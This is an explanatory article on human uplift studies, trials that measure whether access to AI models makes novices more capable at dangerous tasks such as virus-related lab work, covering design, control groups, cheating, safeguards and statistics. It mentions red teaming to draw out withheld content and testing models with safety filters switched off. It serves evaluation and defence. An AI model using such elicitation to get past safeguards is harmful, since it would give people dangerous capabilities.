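# Human uplift studies: measuring whether AI models make people more capable of causing harm

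## What is a human uplift study, and why test people as well as models?

A human uplift study is a controlled study of how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. For example, researchers might give two groups of beginners the same laboratory task, and let one group use a chatbot and the internet while the other uses only the internet. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second succeed, the uplift, meaning the change in success rate due to chatbot access, is 10 percentage points. Developers and governments want these figures because a model that helps a beginner with ordinary science or programming might also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

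*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment very close to this example. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to work with the internet and large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI system behind chatbots), and 76 to work with the internet alone. For eight weeks, without human guidance, they attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs finished the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them. With so few successes in either group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

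### What would have happened anyway

Uplift is the difference between how people do with a model and how the same people would have done without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for studies of this kind, defines the effect of a treatment the same way. Nobody can observe both outcomes directly, because a person cannot both use the model and not use it. Studies therefore compare a treatment group, which gets the model, with a control group of comparable people who do not.

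A randomised controlled trial assigns people at random to work with or without the model, so that the groups differ systematically only in whether they have it. This avoids problems with two other designs. If researchers tested people once, gave them the model and tested them again eight weeks later, they would attribute all of the improvement to the model, even though people also improve with practice in the laboratory. If they compared people who already use AI with people who don't, the AI users might do better because early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated to begin with.

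Some uplift studies are only partly randomised. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten of their 57 participants alternate between working with and without models from task to task, so that each served as their own comparison. They assigned each of the other 47 to a single condition for the coding tasks.

The control group always has some tools, and the result depends on which, so an uplift figure means very little unless the control condition is reported with it. In the Active Site trial, the control group had Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, while the researchers blocked chatbots on the participants' laptops and on the network. Zhang and colleagues had to keep their control group away from the AI summaries that now appear above ordinary search results. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports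 interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one. One of them gave the example of AI coding assistants. Programmers already had automatic completion, so a study of the assistants measures what they add to it.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk applies the same reasoning to society instead of one person's performance. It is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) put the term at the centre of the argument over open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The paper defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models raise the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Across seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, it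 found that past studies had mostly failed to assess this added risk clearly.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, apply the idea to the individual user. They define "harmful capability uplift" as the marginal increase in a person's ability to cause harm with a model, compared with conventional tools. A model may make someone better at one step towards a weapon, but if the remaining steps stay as hard as before, the risk to society might hardly change. An uplift study measures the change in the person's ability, which is evidence about the risk to society.

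Researchers must choose what to compare a new model with. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing a new open model with existing tools and proprietary models, because a model that only repeats what is already cheap and accessible adds little risk. This is sensible for a single release but can mislead over a series of releases, because each model may add little to the one before while the gap between AI and the internet alone keeps growing. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Testing whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one therefore requires a different control group from testing whether AI has made people more dangerous.

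### Who takes part, and in what

Most of the relevant studies test novices, people with little or no training in the field, but each study defines the term differently. Zhang and colleagues counted anyone with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, and 47 of their 57 novices had a background in science or engineering and could program. In the Active Site trial, about four in five participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, although most scored low on a survey of biology experience. The participants in both studies were bright beginners with more scientific background than a random member of the public.

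Novices also do not represent everyone who might misuse a model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest gain by these actors could matter more. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

Researchers need to choose the task as carefully as the participants. They cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. The study's value then depends on how well the proxy represents the dangerous task. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that nobody has reason to care about uplift measured in an unrealistic test environment. Vaccaro and colleagues would like researchers to use other safe tasks to measure how well performance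 on one task predicts performance on another before they extend any finding to the dangerous case.

Proxy tasks in biology are either in silico or wet-lab. An in silico task is done entirely on a computer, such as analysing a sequence or answering a troubleshooting question. A wet-lab task tests whether people can carry out the physical work in a laboratory, handling biological or chemical materials. The two kinds of task have produced different results. Zhang and colleagues, working in silico, found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, whereas Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in completing the core laboratory tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing estimates across such different kinds of study.

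### What a benchmark score leaves open

All this is slow and expensive compared with the usual way of testing a model, which is to score it, without human participants, on a fixed set of tasks called a benchmark. Anyone with access can run a benchmark again on the next model within hours or days. On one benchmark in early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an essay by one of the Active Site trial's organisers for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

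A score like that measures what the model can answer when someone who understands the subject has written the question. A beginner has to work out what to ask and how to ask it in a way that draws out the model's best performance (researchers call this elicitation). The beginner must then tell a good answer from a bad one and carry it out. Benchmark scores don't measure whether a beginner can do any of this.

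People miss out on a good deal of what models can do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with chatbots never uploaded a picture. A photograph of a failed experiment might have helped them find the fault, though according to METR's essay nobody yet knows whether it would have. The models also made mistakes. On one of the harder tasks, participants with chatbots made their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate. Written questions also don't test what Hong and colleagues call tacit knowledge, the feel for the work that comes from practice.

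Benchmarks can also understate the risk. Most biology benchmarks ask the model each question once and grade the answer. A determined person can question several models for hours, check their answers against each other and return with the next problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single-question test could understate what such a person might achieve. Readers therefore can't tell from a benchmark score alone whether it overstates or understates the risk.

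This mattered less when the models were weak. METR's essay explains that as long as models did worse than experts, companies could use the low scores to help rule out danger. Once models passed the experts on most of these tests, the scores could no longer help rule out danger, but they didn't prove it either. What a person could do with the model remained an open question.

Some evaluations use people as assessors rather than test subjects. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an assessment of Google's Gemini models, for which Google asked specialists to judge the answers to 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. This method can show whether an answer is accurate, but not whether reading it would make anyone more capable.

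### What a red-team transcript leaves open

In red teaming, people or automated agents probe a model for dangerous behaviour and try to draw out what it is supposed to withhold. This search for the worst case is useful because it can show developers that a model will produce harmful instructions under pressure, which an average over ordinary users would not reveal.

Red teaming usually lacks a control group. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that it tends to stop as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone finds out whether a user could act on it, and that the reports rarely establish what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. It is hard to tell from a frightening transcript whether it contains only what someone could find in an afternoon at a library or the one piece of advice that a beginner could never have found.

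*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour using chatbots to get information relevant to causing a pandemic. No second group spent the hour without chatbots, so *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates studies of this kind, records no controlled estimate of uplift for the exercise. A red-team exercise with a proper control group is an uplift study, and the same table lists one from 2024 that randomly assigned some red-team cells to use a model and the web and others to use the web alone.

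Developers still need benchmarks and red teaming. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and no developer could repeat such a trial for each of them. METR's essay proposes large trials perhaps twice a year, whose results would help validate the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. Vaccaro and colleagues also want studies to test the model alone, in addition to people alone and people with the model. Without the model-only condition, a researcher cannot easily tell whether a person used the model well or just copied its answer.

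### From medicine to biosecurity

Medical researchers developed the method, the randomised trial, to find out whether a treatment causes a recovery or merely comes before one. Economists, other social scientists and researchers who study how people use computers later adopted it. Paskov and colleagues trace the uplift study to all of these fields.

The use of human uplift studies for catastrophic risk grew out of a worry that took shape in 2023. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* appeared that year, as did *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, which made the general argument that few people can cause large-scale biological harm, and that language models might increase their number by making existing knowledge easier to reach. Because this is a claim about what people could do, testing it calls for an experiment on people.

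Biology has had the most attention ever since. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, six were mainly about biology or biological risk, and the rest covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine, social science and other fields. Biology gets this attention partly because leading AI companies and governments have named biological misuse among the most important emerging risks to study. Interest also grew when models began to beat experts on the benchmarks. A written test of a model is also an especially poor guide to what its users can do in biology, because performing a procedure takes more than reading about it.

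### The trouble with the word "uplift"

The term "uplift" implies that AI improves people's performance, but studies sometimes find no improvement. Paskov and colleagues keep the term because it is established in policy circles, but they call it a misnomer and point to a trial of software developers in which access to AI did not improve performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main label, arguing that the word presents improvement as the expected outcome and so biases how researchers design, analyse and report their studies. It prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero.

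The guidelines also criticise the word "uplift" because organisations use it for different things. The research institute RAND means any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. Anthropic ties it to CBRN risks without giving a methodological definition. OpenAI seldom uses the word, but has applied it to the improvement of one model over another, with no human in the comparison. A policymaker who combines "uplift" findings from these four sources may therefore be combining measurements of different things. The guidelines recommend that researchers instead name the AI system, the people, the outcome and the comparison each time, which is clumsy but leaves little ambiguity.

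"Uplift" is best defined as the change in performance that access to AI causes, whether that change is a gain, a loss or nothing. Taken literally, the word covers only gains, but it is too well established to disappear. In the study by Hong and colleagues, the group with chatbots finished the core tasks slightly less often than the other group. The study used a one-sided test for its main result, which checks only whether the group with chatbots did better, because that is the question that matters for safety.

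## How is an uplift study designed, and what can spoil it?

The design of an uplift study determines most of what its result can mean. The fullest account of how researchers design these studies comes from interviews that Paskov and colleagues, a team led from RAND, held with 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. The practitioners discussed 16 studies, 15 of which were randomised trials that compared at least one group with AI and one without. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven of the studies looked in some way at whether AI could help someone who intends serious harm. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about the trials that developers run on their own models.

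To see how the design choices fit together, suppose a guild of watchmakers worries that chatbots will let untrained people service antique watches at home, and pays for an uplift study to find out. A badly serviced watch hurts nobody, but the guild has much the same problem as someone studying weapons. The work takes a long time and requires manual skill, and the guild can't let volunteers work on real antique watches.

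### The threat and its stand-in

The guild first has to say exactly what it fears, for example that someone who has never opened a watch, working alone with ordinary tools and a chatbot, could get a stopped antique running within a month. This specifies the person, the help available, the goal and the time allowed, so the guild can check every later choice against it. "Chatbots help people with watches" would be too vague to test. Paskov and colleagues report that the threats behind real misuse studies are often poorly specified, which makes it hard to judge whether a task represents them well.

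Volunteers would ruin antiques, so the guild gives each of them a cheap modern watch that has stopped because it is dirty. They succeed if the watch runs and keeps time to within 30 seconds a day. This proxy task leaves out finding parts that nobody makes any more, which may be the hardest part of the real job. Similarly, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. The researchers warn that their results therefore don't show whether a participant could carry out a whole project alone. Even a good proxy covers only one route to the goal, so finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

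One remedy, which a practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues, is to survey specialists and decision-makers before the study starts and record what each possible result on the proxy would imply for the real world. The guild could ask ten watchmakers how worried they would be if half the novices succeeded. If it asked after the study, the watchmakers might shift their standards to fit the results.

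Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to check how well a proxy predicts scores on other safe tasks. They suggest a passing mark, for example that the proxy should account for more than a quarter of the variation in those scores, in data the researchers did not use to fit the prediction. The guild could test whether people who do well with modern watches also do well with old alarm clocks, which it doesn't mind losing. But nobody can test the prediction on the dangerous task itself.

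A study can also underestimate uplift if its task gives the control group information the model would have supplied. On one long task, Zhang and colleagues gave all their novices the published paper that described the underlying method, while the models had to find the literature themselves. They think giving out the paper probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

### Choosing the participants

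The guild has to turn "someone who has never opened a watch" into a rule for admitting participants. Hong and colleagues admitted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. A limit on experience doesn't screen for aptitude, though. A jeweller who has never opened a watch still has more relevant skills than an accountant who hasn't. The guild should therefore ask about related skills, and it shouldn't recruit through posters in its own shops, which would attract enthusiasts.

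In most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, researchers recruited whoever was easiest to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. One practitioner who studied legal work used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Studies of misuse must also rely on stand-ins, because nobody can recruit actual attackers.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about the technology. A study will probably understate the risk if its participants are less skilled with AI than the people in the threat model. Having more skilled users in one group also distorts the comparison between groups.

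The usual remedy is to measure this skill in advance and randomise within each skill level. If 40 of the guild's 120 volunteers use chatbots every day, the guild randomly assigns 20 of them to each group and divides the other 80 the same way. Researchers can also adjust for skill in the analysis, but only if they measured it.

### The control group in a world full of AI

The guild gives 60 people the internet and a chatbot, and gives the other 60 only the internet. Its staff should not assign people to the groups, because they might be tempted to put the volunteers with the steadiest hands in one group. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, an independent statistician assigned participants using a public source of random numbers, in a way that others could audit. The study staff could not see the list of assignments.

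Defining "the internet alone" is harder. Hong and colleagues blocked even the AI summaries in search results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, left search engines available to programmers working without AI, even though some search engines use AI behind the scenes. Other studies have given the control group access to human experts or alternative software.

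The right control depends on the question. To measure the effect of AI as a whole, the guild should block all AI for the control group, including the search summaries. To measure what a chatbot adds to the tools people already have, it should leave the summaries in place. Blocking all AI becomes more artificial every year as companies build it into ordinary software. The practitioners suggested that the field agree on standard sets of tools for control groups in common settings, so that readers could at least compare studies.

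### What each comparison can answer

A two-group trial answers only one question. Researchers who have others can add a condition in which the model works alone, a group of experts, or a crossover, in which the same people work first without the model and then with it.

| Comparison | Question it answers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet and model, against novices with internet only | How much does access to the model change what novices can do? | AI that reaches the control group |
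| Novices with the model, against the model alone | Do people add to what the model can do, or hold it back? | Refusals by the model, and physical work it cannot do |
| Novices with the model, against experts with internet only | Does the model bring novices up to a trained person's level? | Experts who had less time or less reason to try |
| The same people without the model, then with it | How much does each person's performance change? | Practice between the two attempts |

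The model-alone condition works only for tasks on a computer. The guild could test a chatbot on written questions about the watch, but not on the repair. Refusals also complicate the score. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a zero when they tested models alone on their long virology task, so the scores reflect the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. Vaccaro and colleagues add that with all three conditions, researchers can look for "synergy", where the person and the model together do better than either does alone.

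Testing experts shows how the novices' results compare with professional skill. If the chatbot raises the novices' success rate from 10% to 20%, the guild still doesn't know whether 20% is close to a professional's rate or far below it. It could find out by testing ten watchmakers with the same tools and the same number of hours. If the conditions differ, the comparison favors one group. For the study by Zhang and colleagues, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models or colleagues. Anyone who compares them with the novices needs to check how long the novices had on the same questions.

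In a crossover, each volunteer services one watch without the chatbot and then a second watch with it. This removes the effect of differences in dexterity between people, but the second watch is easier because they have already taken one apart. Reversing the order for half the volunteers helps only partly, because that half still know what the chatbot taught them on the first watch when they start the second. The guild can correct for practice by adding a group that services both watches without the chatbot and subtracting that group's improvement from the other volunteers' improvement.

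In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten participants alternated between conditions. Carry-over was probably a smaller problem for them, because answering one biology question teaches a person less about the next.

### The model and its safeguards

The guild has to decide which model to test and whether to leave its safeguards on. Chatbots will discuss watches, but they refuse some questions about weapons. A study that uses the public product with its safeguards measures what an ordinary user could get from it. If the developer switches the safeguards off, the study comes closer to measuring what the model could give someone who had found a way round them. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. A study that finds no uplift from a model that kept refusing has tested the refusals, so it doesn't show that the model lacks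 the knowledge.

The model may also change during the study. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the model had readily run code and installed tools when the team planned the experiment, but later refused much more often, although its name hadn't changed. The team could no longer get the earlier version. With three months of unnoticed updates, the practitioner said, "you're comparing apples and oranges". Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems practitioners reported into nine kinds and judged this the only one with little or no precedent in earlier trials.

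If the AI service is updated during a study, the damage to the results depends on which participants get the update and when. If everyone in the treatment group gets it on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing service over several weeks. If some participants get it before others, people in the same group have received different treatments.

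Hong and colleagues let the available models change during their trial to keep it realistic. They gave participants OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

The practitioners would most like the developer to guarantee a fixed version of the model for the length of the study and to label every version clearly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends fixing the version. Outside researchers can't do this without the developer's cooperation, and a frozen model may be out of date by the time they publish. A short study reduces both problems, so the guild plans for four weeks.

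### Training and pay

The guild spends an afternoon teaching all 120 volunteers to use a chatbot before assigning them to groups. If it trained only the treatment group, it could not separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the lesson. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of general training before assignment. The lessons covered how to use features such as image analysis and how to handle false answers, and avoided examples from the study's tasks.

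Four hours of training may not have been enough. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the task the researchers examined. Hong and colleagues suspect that the participants lacked the prompting skill they needed, and suggest more training in future trials. Vaccaro and colleagues would like studies to deliberately vary the training, the software tools around the model, and the time people have to get used to the model. The guild could give half of its chatbot group a week of lessons and see whether the lessons help.

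It is hard to pay participants in a way that motivates them without also tempting them to cheat. A volunteer on an hourly wage may be less determined to succeed than a real attacker. A bonus for every working watch would make both groups try harder, but it would also give the control group a reason to consult a chatbot in secret. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks an hourly wage, with no reward for performance, and argue that these participants had little reason to cheat. But the participants may also have had less reason to persist with a difficult question.

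### Cheating and spillover

People in the control group of an uplift study may have a chatbot on their phones, whereas patients in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug. A practitioner who drew this contrast for Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in uplift studies, especially when the control group has internet access. Cheating also tends to make the models look safer than they are. If some of the guild's control group ask a chatbot for help and it works, their success rate rises, the gap between the groups shrinks, and the guild may conclude that chatbots are harmless.

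Hong and colleagues took strict precautions. They supplied laptops and phones, blocked email and messaging, and let people read online forums but not post questions. Participants could not study the tasks at home. At the end, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The true number could be higher, because some people may not have confessed. Some of the practitioners recommend an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers can exclude their data.

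Zhang and colleagues recorded every use of the models on their own platform, but could not rule out use elsewhere. A few participants also found the exact questions from two public benchmarks posted online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early. Few of the other benchmark's questions could be found online, so they asked participants not to look at the answers.

Spillover happens when the benefit of the model reaches the control group through other people. For example, a volunteer with a chatbot might learn how to hold a tiny spring and tell someone in the control group over lunch. The guild can prevent most of this by having the groups come in on different days. Hong and colleagues put their groups in separate spaces. Where people regularly work together, as in a school or an office, researchers can assign whole classes or teams instead of individuals, although this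 requires more participants. Longer and more natural studies give people more chances to talk, which Paskov and colleagues describe as a recurring trade-off between realism and control.

### How long to give people

With or without a chatbot, hardly anyone will finish if the guild allows two hours, and nearly everyone may if it allows a year. The two groups will then have similar results, and the study will find no uplift, however useful the chatbot is. The time limit should come from the threat model, in this case a month, and a pilot should check that the task is neither too hard nor too easy to finish in that time.

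Researchers can still misjudge how hard the tasks are after a pilot. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and tested the tasks before running 39 four-hour sessions, but novices found the work as a whole much harder than expected and growing cells much easier. They suggest larger pilots or longer trials. For tasks on a computer, the interviewee from an AI company suggested a cheaper check, letting AI agents attempt the tasks first to expose confusing instructions or unintended shortcuts. This would only supplement a pilot with people, because an agent is a poor guide to how long a person will take.

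Researchers can also record participants' progress. Zhang and colleagues collected participants' best guesses at regular intervals to see when the model helped most and when it stopped helping. Hong and colleagues set an easier milestone for each task in addition to full success. The guild could record when each volunteer finishes taking the watch apart, when they finish cleaning it, when they have put it back together and when they hear it tick. If almost nobody finishes, these records may still show whether the chatbot group got further.

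### Grading and expectations

Graders' opinions of AI may affect their scores if they know which participants used a model. To prevent this, a study can label each piece of work with a random code, mix the two groups' work together and measure the results by machine. In the study by Hong and colleagues, two couriers who had no part in the grading or analysis collected coded samples, and staff mixed samples from both groups before testing them. The people who assessed the work and analysed the data did not know who had used a model.

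Participants always know whether they have been given a chatbot, because no placebo could pass for a working one. People who believe they have a powerful assistant may work with more confidence, and people who feel left out may give up early or try harder to prove they can do without it. These beliefs can also change during a study. Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, the internet group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them, while the chatbot group became less convinced that it was helping.

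Whether these expectations spoil a result depends on what the study is for. They distort a measurement of how good the model's advice is. But they may belong in a study of what happens when the public gets the model, because a real novice who trusts a chatbot may keep trying for that reason. The guild can describe the study to volunteers in neutral terms and ask them at the start how much they expect a chatbot to help. Blind grading keeps the assessors' expectations from affecting the result, but not the participants'.

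### Writing the analysis down in advance

Once the watches are back, the guild could count how many run, how many keep good time or how many screws went missing, or it could measure how long the repairs took. With so many possible measures, one may well favour the chatbot by luck. The guild therefore registers its main measure and method of analysis before the study begins, with a date that outsiders can check.

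Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants started, and a detailed statistical plan later, before they knew who was in which group. On the second day they added an easier standard for moving on from the first task, because so few people were passing. After the trial they also relaxed the criterion for success in one of the later tasks. Changes like these would normally be suspicious, but the researchers reported both and made the second before they learned which group it would favour.

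Registration protects against selective reporting only if researchers publish their results for every measure they registered. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for the final claim, which must state the people and the task, the AI they had, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. The guild could fill in everything except the result before the study. The claim "AI makes anyone a watchmaker" would not fit the template, because it omits the size of the effect, the comparison and the period.

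### What developers believed and what the study measured

METR's trial of software developers suggests that people can't accurately report how much AI helps them, so studies have to measure it. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their projects, such as fixing bugs or adding features. The researchers randomly chose which tasks could be done with AI and measured how long each one took.

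The jobs took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers predicted fairly well how long each job would take, but they misjudged how AI affected those times. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 is perfect. Before any adjustment, jobs with AI took 34% longer on average, but by chance those jobs were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The 19% figure adjusts for that difference in difficulty.

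Several design choices strengthen the result. The developers defined each job before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so access to AI could not inflate the number of jobs by leading them to split their work into smaller pieces. The researchers checked 54 screen recordings for cheating and found 3 cases. Developers did not have to use AI when it was available, so the trial, like most uplift studies, measured the effect of access. One weakness is that the developers reported their own working times, although the researchers could compare these with the recordings.

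The study was small, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% to a 39% increase in time. It tested tools from early 2025 on developers who knew their projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues caution against applying the slowdown to other programmers. The more useful finding for people who design uplift studies is the gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured performance. The developers thought the tools had saved them 20% of their time, but even the most favourable end of the interval is a 2% increase. A study that asks novices whether a chatbot helped them measures their confidence, which may be quite different from their performance.

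### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to give up AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had been randomly assigned to the condition without AI.

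Random assignment can't fix this, because it balances only what enters the study, and these people and jobs dropped out beforehand. They included the jobs on which AI would have saved the most time, so METR thinks its figures probably understate the true effect. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and the new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower), but both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

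METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away, so it's unclear from the trial how much of the reluctance to take part came from AI alone. Time had become harder to measure too, because developers set an AI agent to work on one job and turned to another while they waited.

METR is considering several other designs, each with drawbacks. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Researchers could choose the jobs themselves, which would stop developers from holding any back but make the trial less realistic than the original. They could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. Developers would then be less selective about which jobs they submit, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part, and the study would be less able to detect an effect.

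METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April to estimate how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ because people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A survey avoids having to find a control group, but it relies on the kind of self-assessment that misled the developers in 2025.

Studies of dangerous skills are less exposed to this problem for now, because novices in a laboratory aren't giving up a familiar way of working and the researchers choose the tasks. But every such trial must exclude people who refuse random assignment, as Hong and colleagues did. As people come to depend more on AI, more of them will refuse, and the remaining participants will be less representative. In a few years, the guild may be able to recruit only people who never liked chatbots for a study that requires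 a month without them.

### Ethical and safety limits

Uplift studies need the same protections as other research on people. An ethics board approved the Active Site trial and its amendments. The participants gave written consent, had safety training before they began, and could leave without losing pay for the hours they had worked.

Studies of dangerous skills can also create the risk they are meant to measure, because participants may leave with those skills. Researchers therefore have to use a safe proxy task, and the more dangerous the real task is, the less the proxy can resemble it. This limits what such studies can find out, even with better methods.

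Publication is risky too, since a detailed report of where novices got stuck and how they got past it could help someone who wants to cause harm. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely ever to be published, for security or commercial reasons. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which weighed the risks of publishing and authorised the paper. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up. According to the paper, funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the trial. Even so, a board without funders would be a better judge of whether to publish a result that the industry might not welcome.

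Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access, in which vetted readers see the full methods and the public sees enough to interpret the result. Registration is difficult for a similar reason, because a public plan for a misuse study might reveal sensitive methods. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep a secure register and have independent experts review each plan before data collection starts. Auditors could then compare the final analysis with the original plan without making the plan public.

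## How is uplift calculated, and how large must a study be?

The analysis plan for an uplift study has to state which of several measures the researchers will use to express the difference between the groups, because the same results can sound impressive in one measure and trivial in another.

If each participant either succeeds or fails, the simplest measure is the difference in success rates. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 53 of the 77 people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8%), as did 42 of the 76 people with only the internet (55.3%). The difference, calculated from the unrounded rates, is 13.6 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 1.25, so people with models were 25% more likely to succeed.

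The odds ratio compares the odds of success in the two groups, where odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The odds were 53 to 24 with models, or 2.21, and 42 to 34 without them, or 1.24, so the odds ratio is about 1.79. The same result can therefore be accurately described as a 13.6-point rise in the success rate, a 25% rise in that rate, or a 79% rise in the odds of success. Readers easily mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio, which exaggerates the effect when success is common. Statisticians use odds anyway because they have no upper limit. A model could double the odds that correspond to a 55% success rate, but it couldn't double the rate itself, which can't exceed 100%.

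A ratio means little without the control group's rate. On another task in the trial, measuring the amount of RNA in a sample, 8 of 77 people succeeded with models and 5 of 76 without. The risk ratio of 1.58 is higher than the one for growing cells, but the success rates differ by only 3.8 percentage points. A ratio of 4.16, which Zhang and colleagues found for accuracy, could describe a rise from 2% to 8% or from 20% to 83%.

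Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% and a trained team's from 40% to 50%. The novice's chance triples while the team's grows by a quarter, but the team gains ten percentage points and the novice only two. This difference between relative and absolute gains underlies the concern in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* about modest gains by well-resourced groups. The number of novices and teams also matters. Two extra points for each of 1,000 novices would mean 20 more successes on average, while ten extra points for each of ten teams would mean one.

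Some tasks produce a score rather than a pass or fail. If graders rate plans from 0 to 10, and the mean score is 5 with a model and 4 without, the difference in means is 1 point. To compare this with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the standardised difference is 0.5. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting both the raw and standardised differences, and deciding before the analysis how large a difference would matter in practice.

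### Four successes against five

The trial's main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people did with models (5.2%) and 5 of 76 did without (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points. The risk ratio is 0.79, meaning the success rate was about a fifth lower with models, but one more success in the treatment group would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and two more to 1.18.

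Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. This interval includes both 0.5 and 2, so the results are compatible with models that halve a novice's chance of success and with models that double it, but they fit poorly with models that quadruple it.

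The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. A textbook approximation makes this visible. It uses the natural logarithm of the risk ratio, which has a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Nearly all of this comes from the 1/4 and the 1/5, the terms for the successes. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a range of 0.22 to 2.83. This is close to the published interval, which comes from a more exact method. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the range would be 0.53 to 1.18, which excludes both a halving and a doubling.

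The trial's p-value for this outcome was 0.759. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment makes no difference. Here, four or more of the nine successes would fall in the treatment group about 76% of the time by chance alone. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

### How many people a study needs

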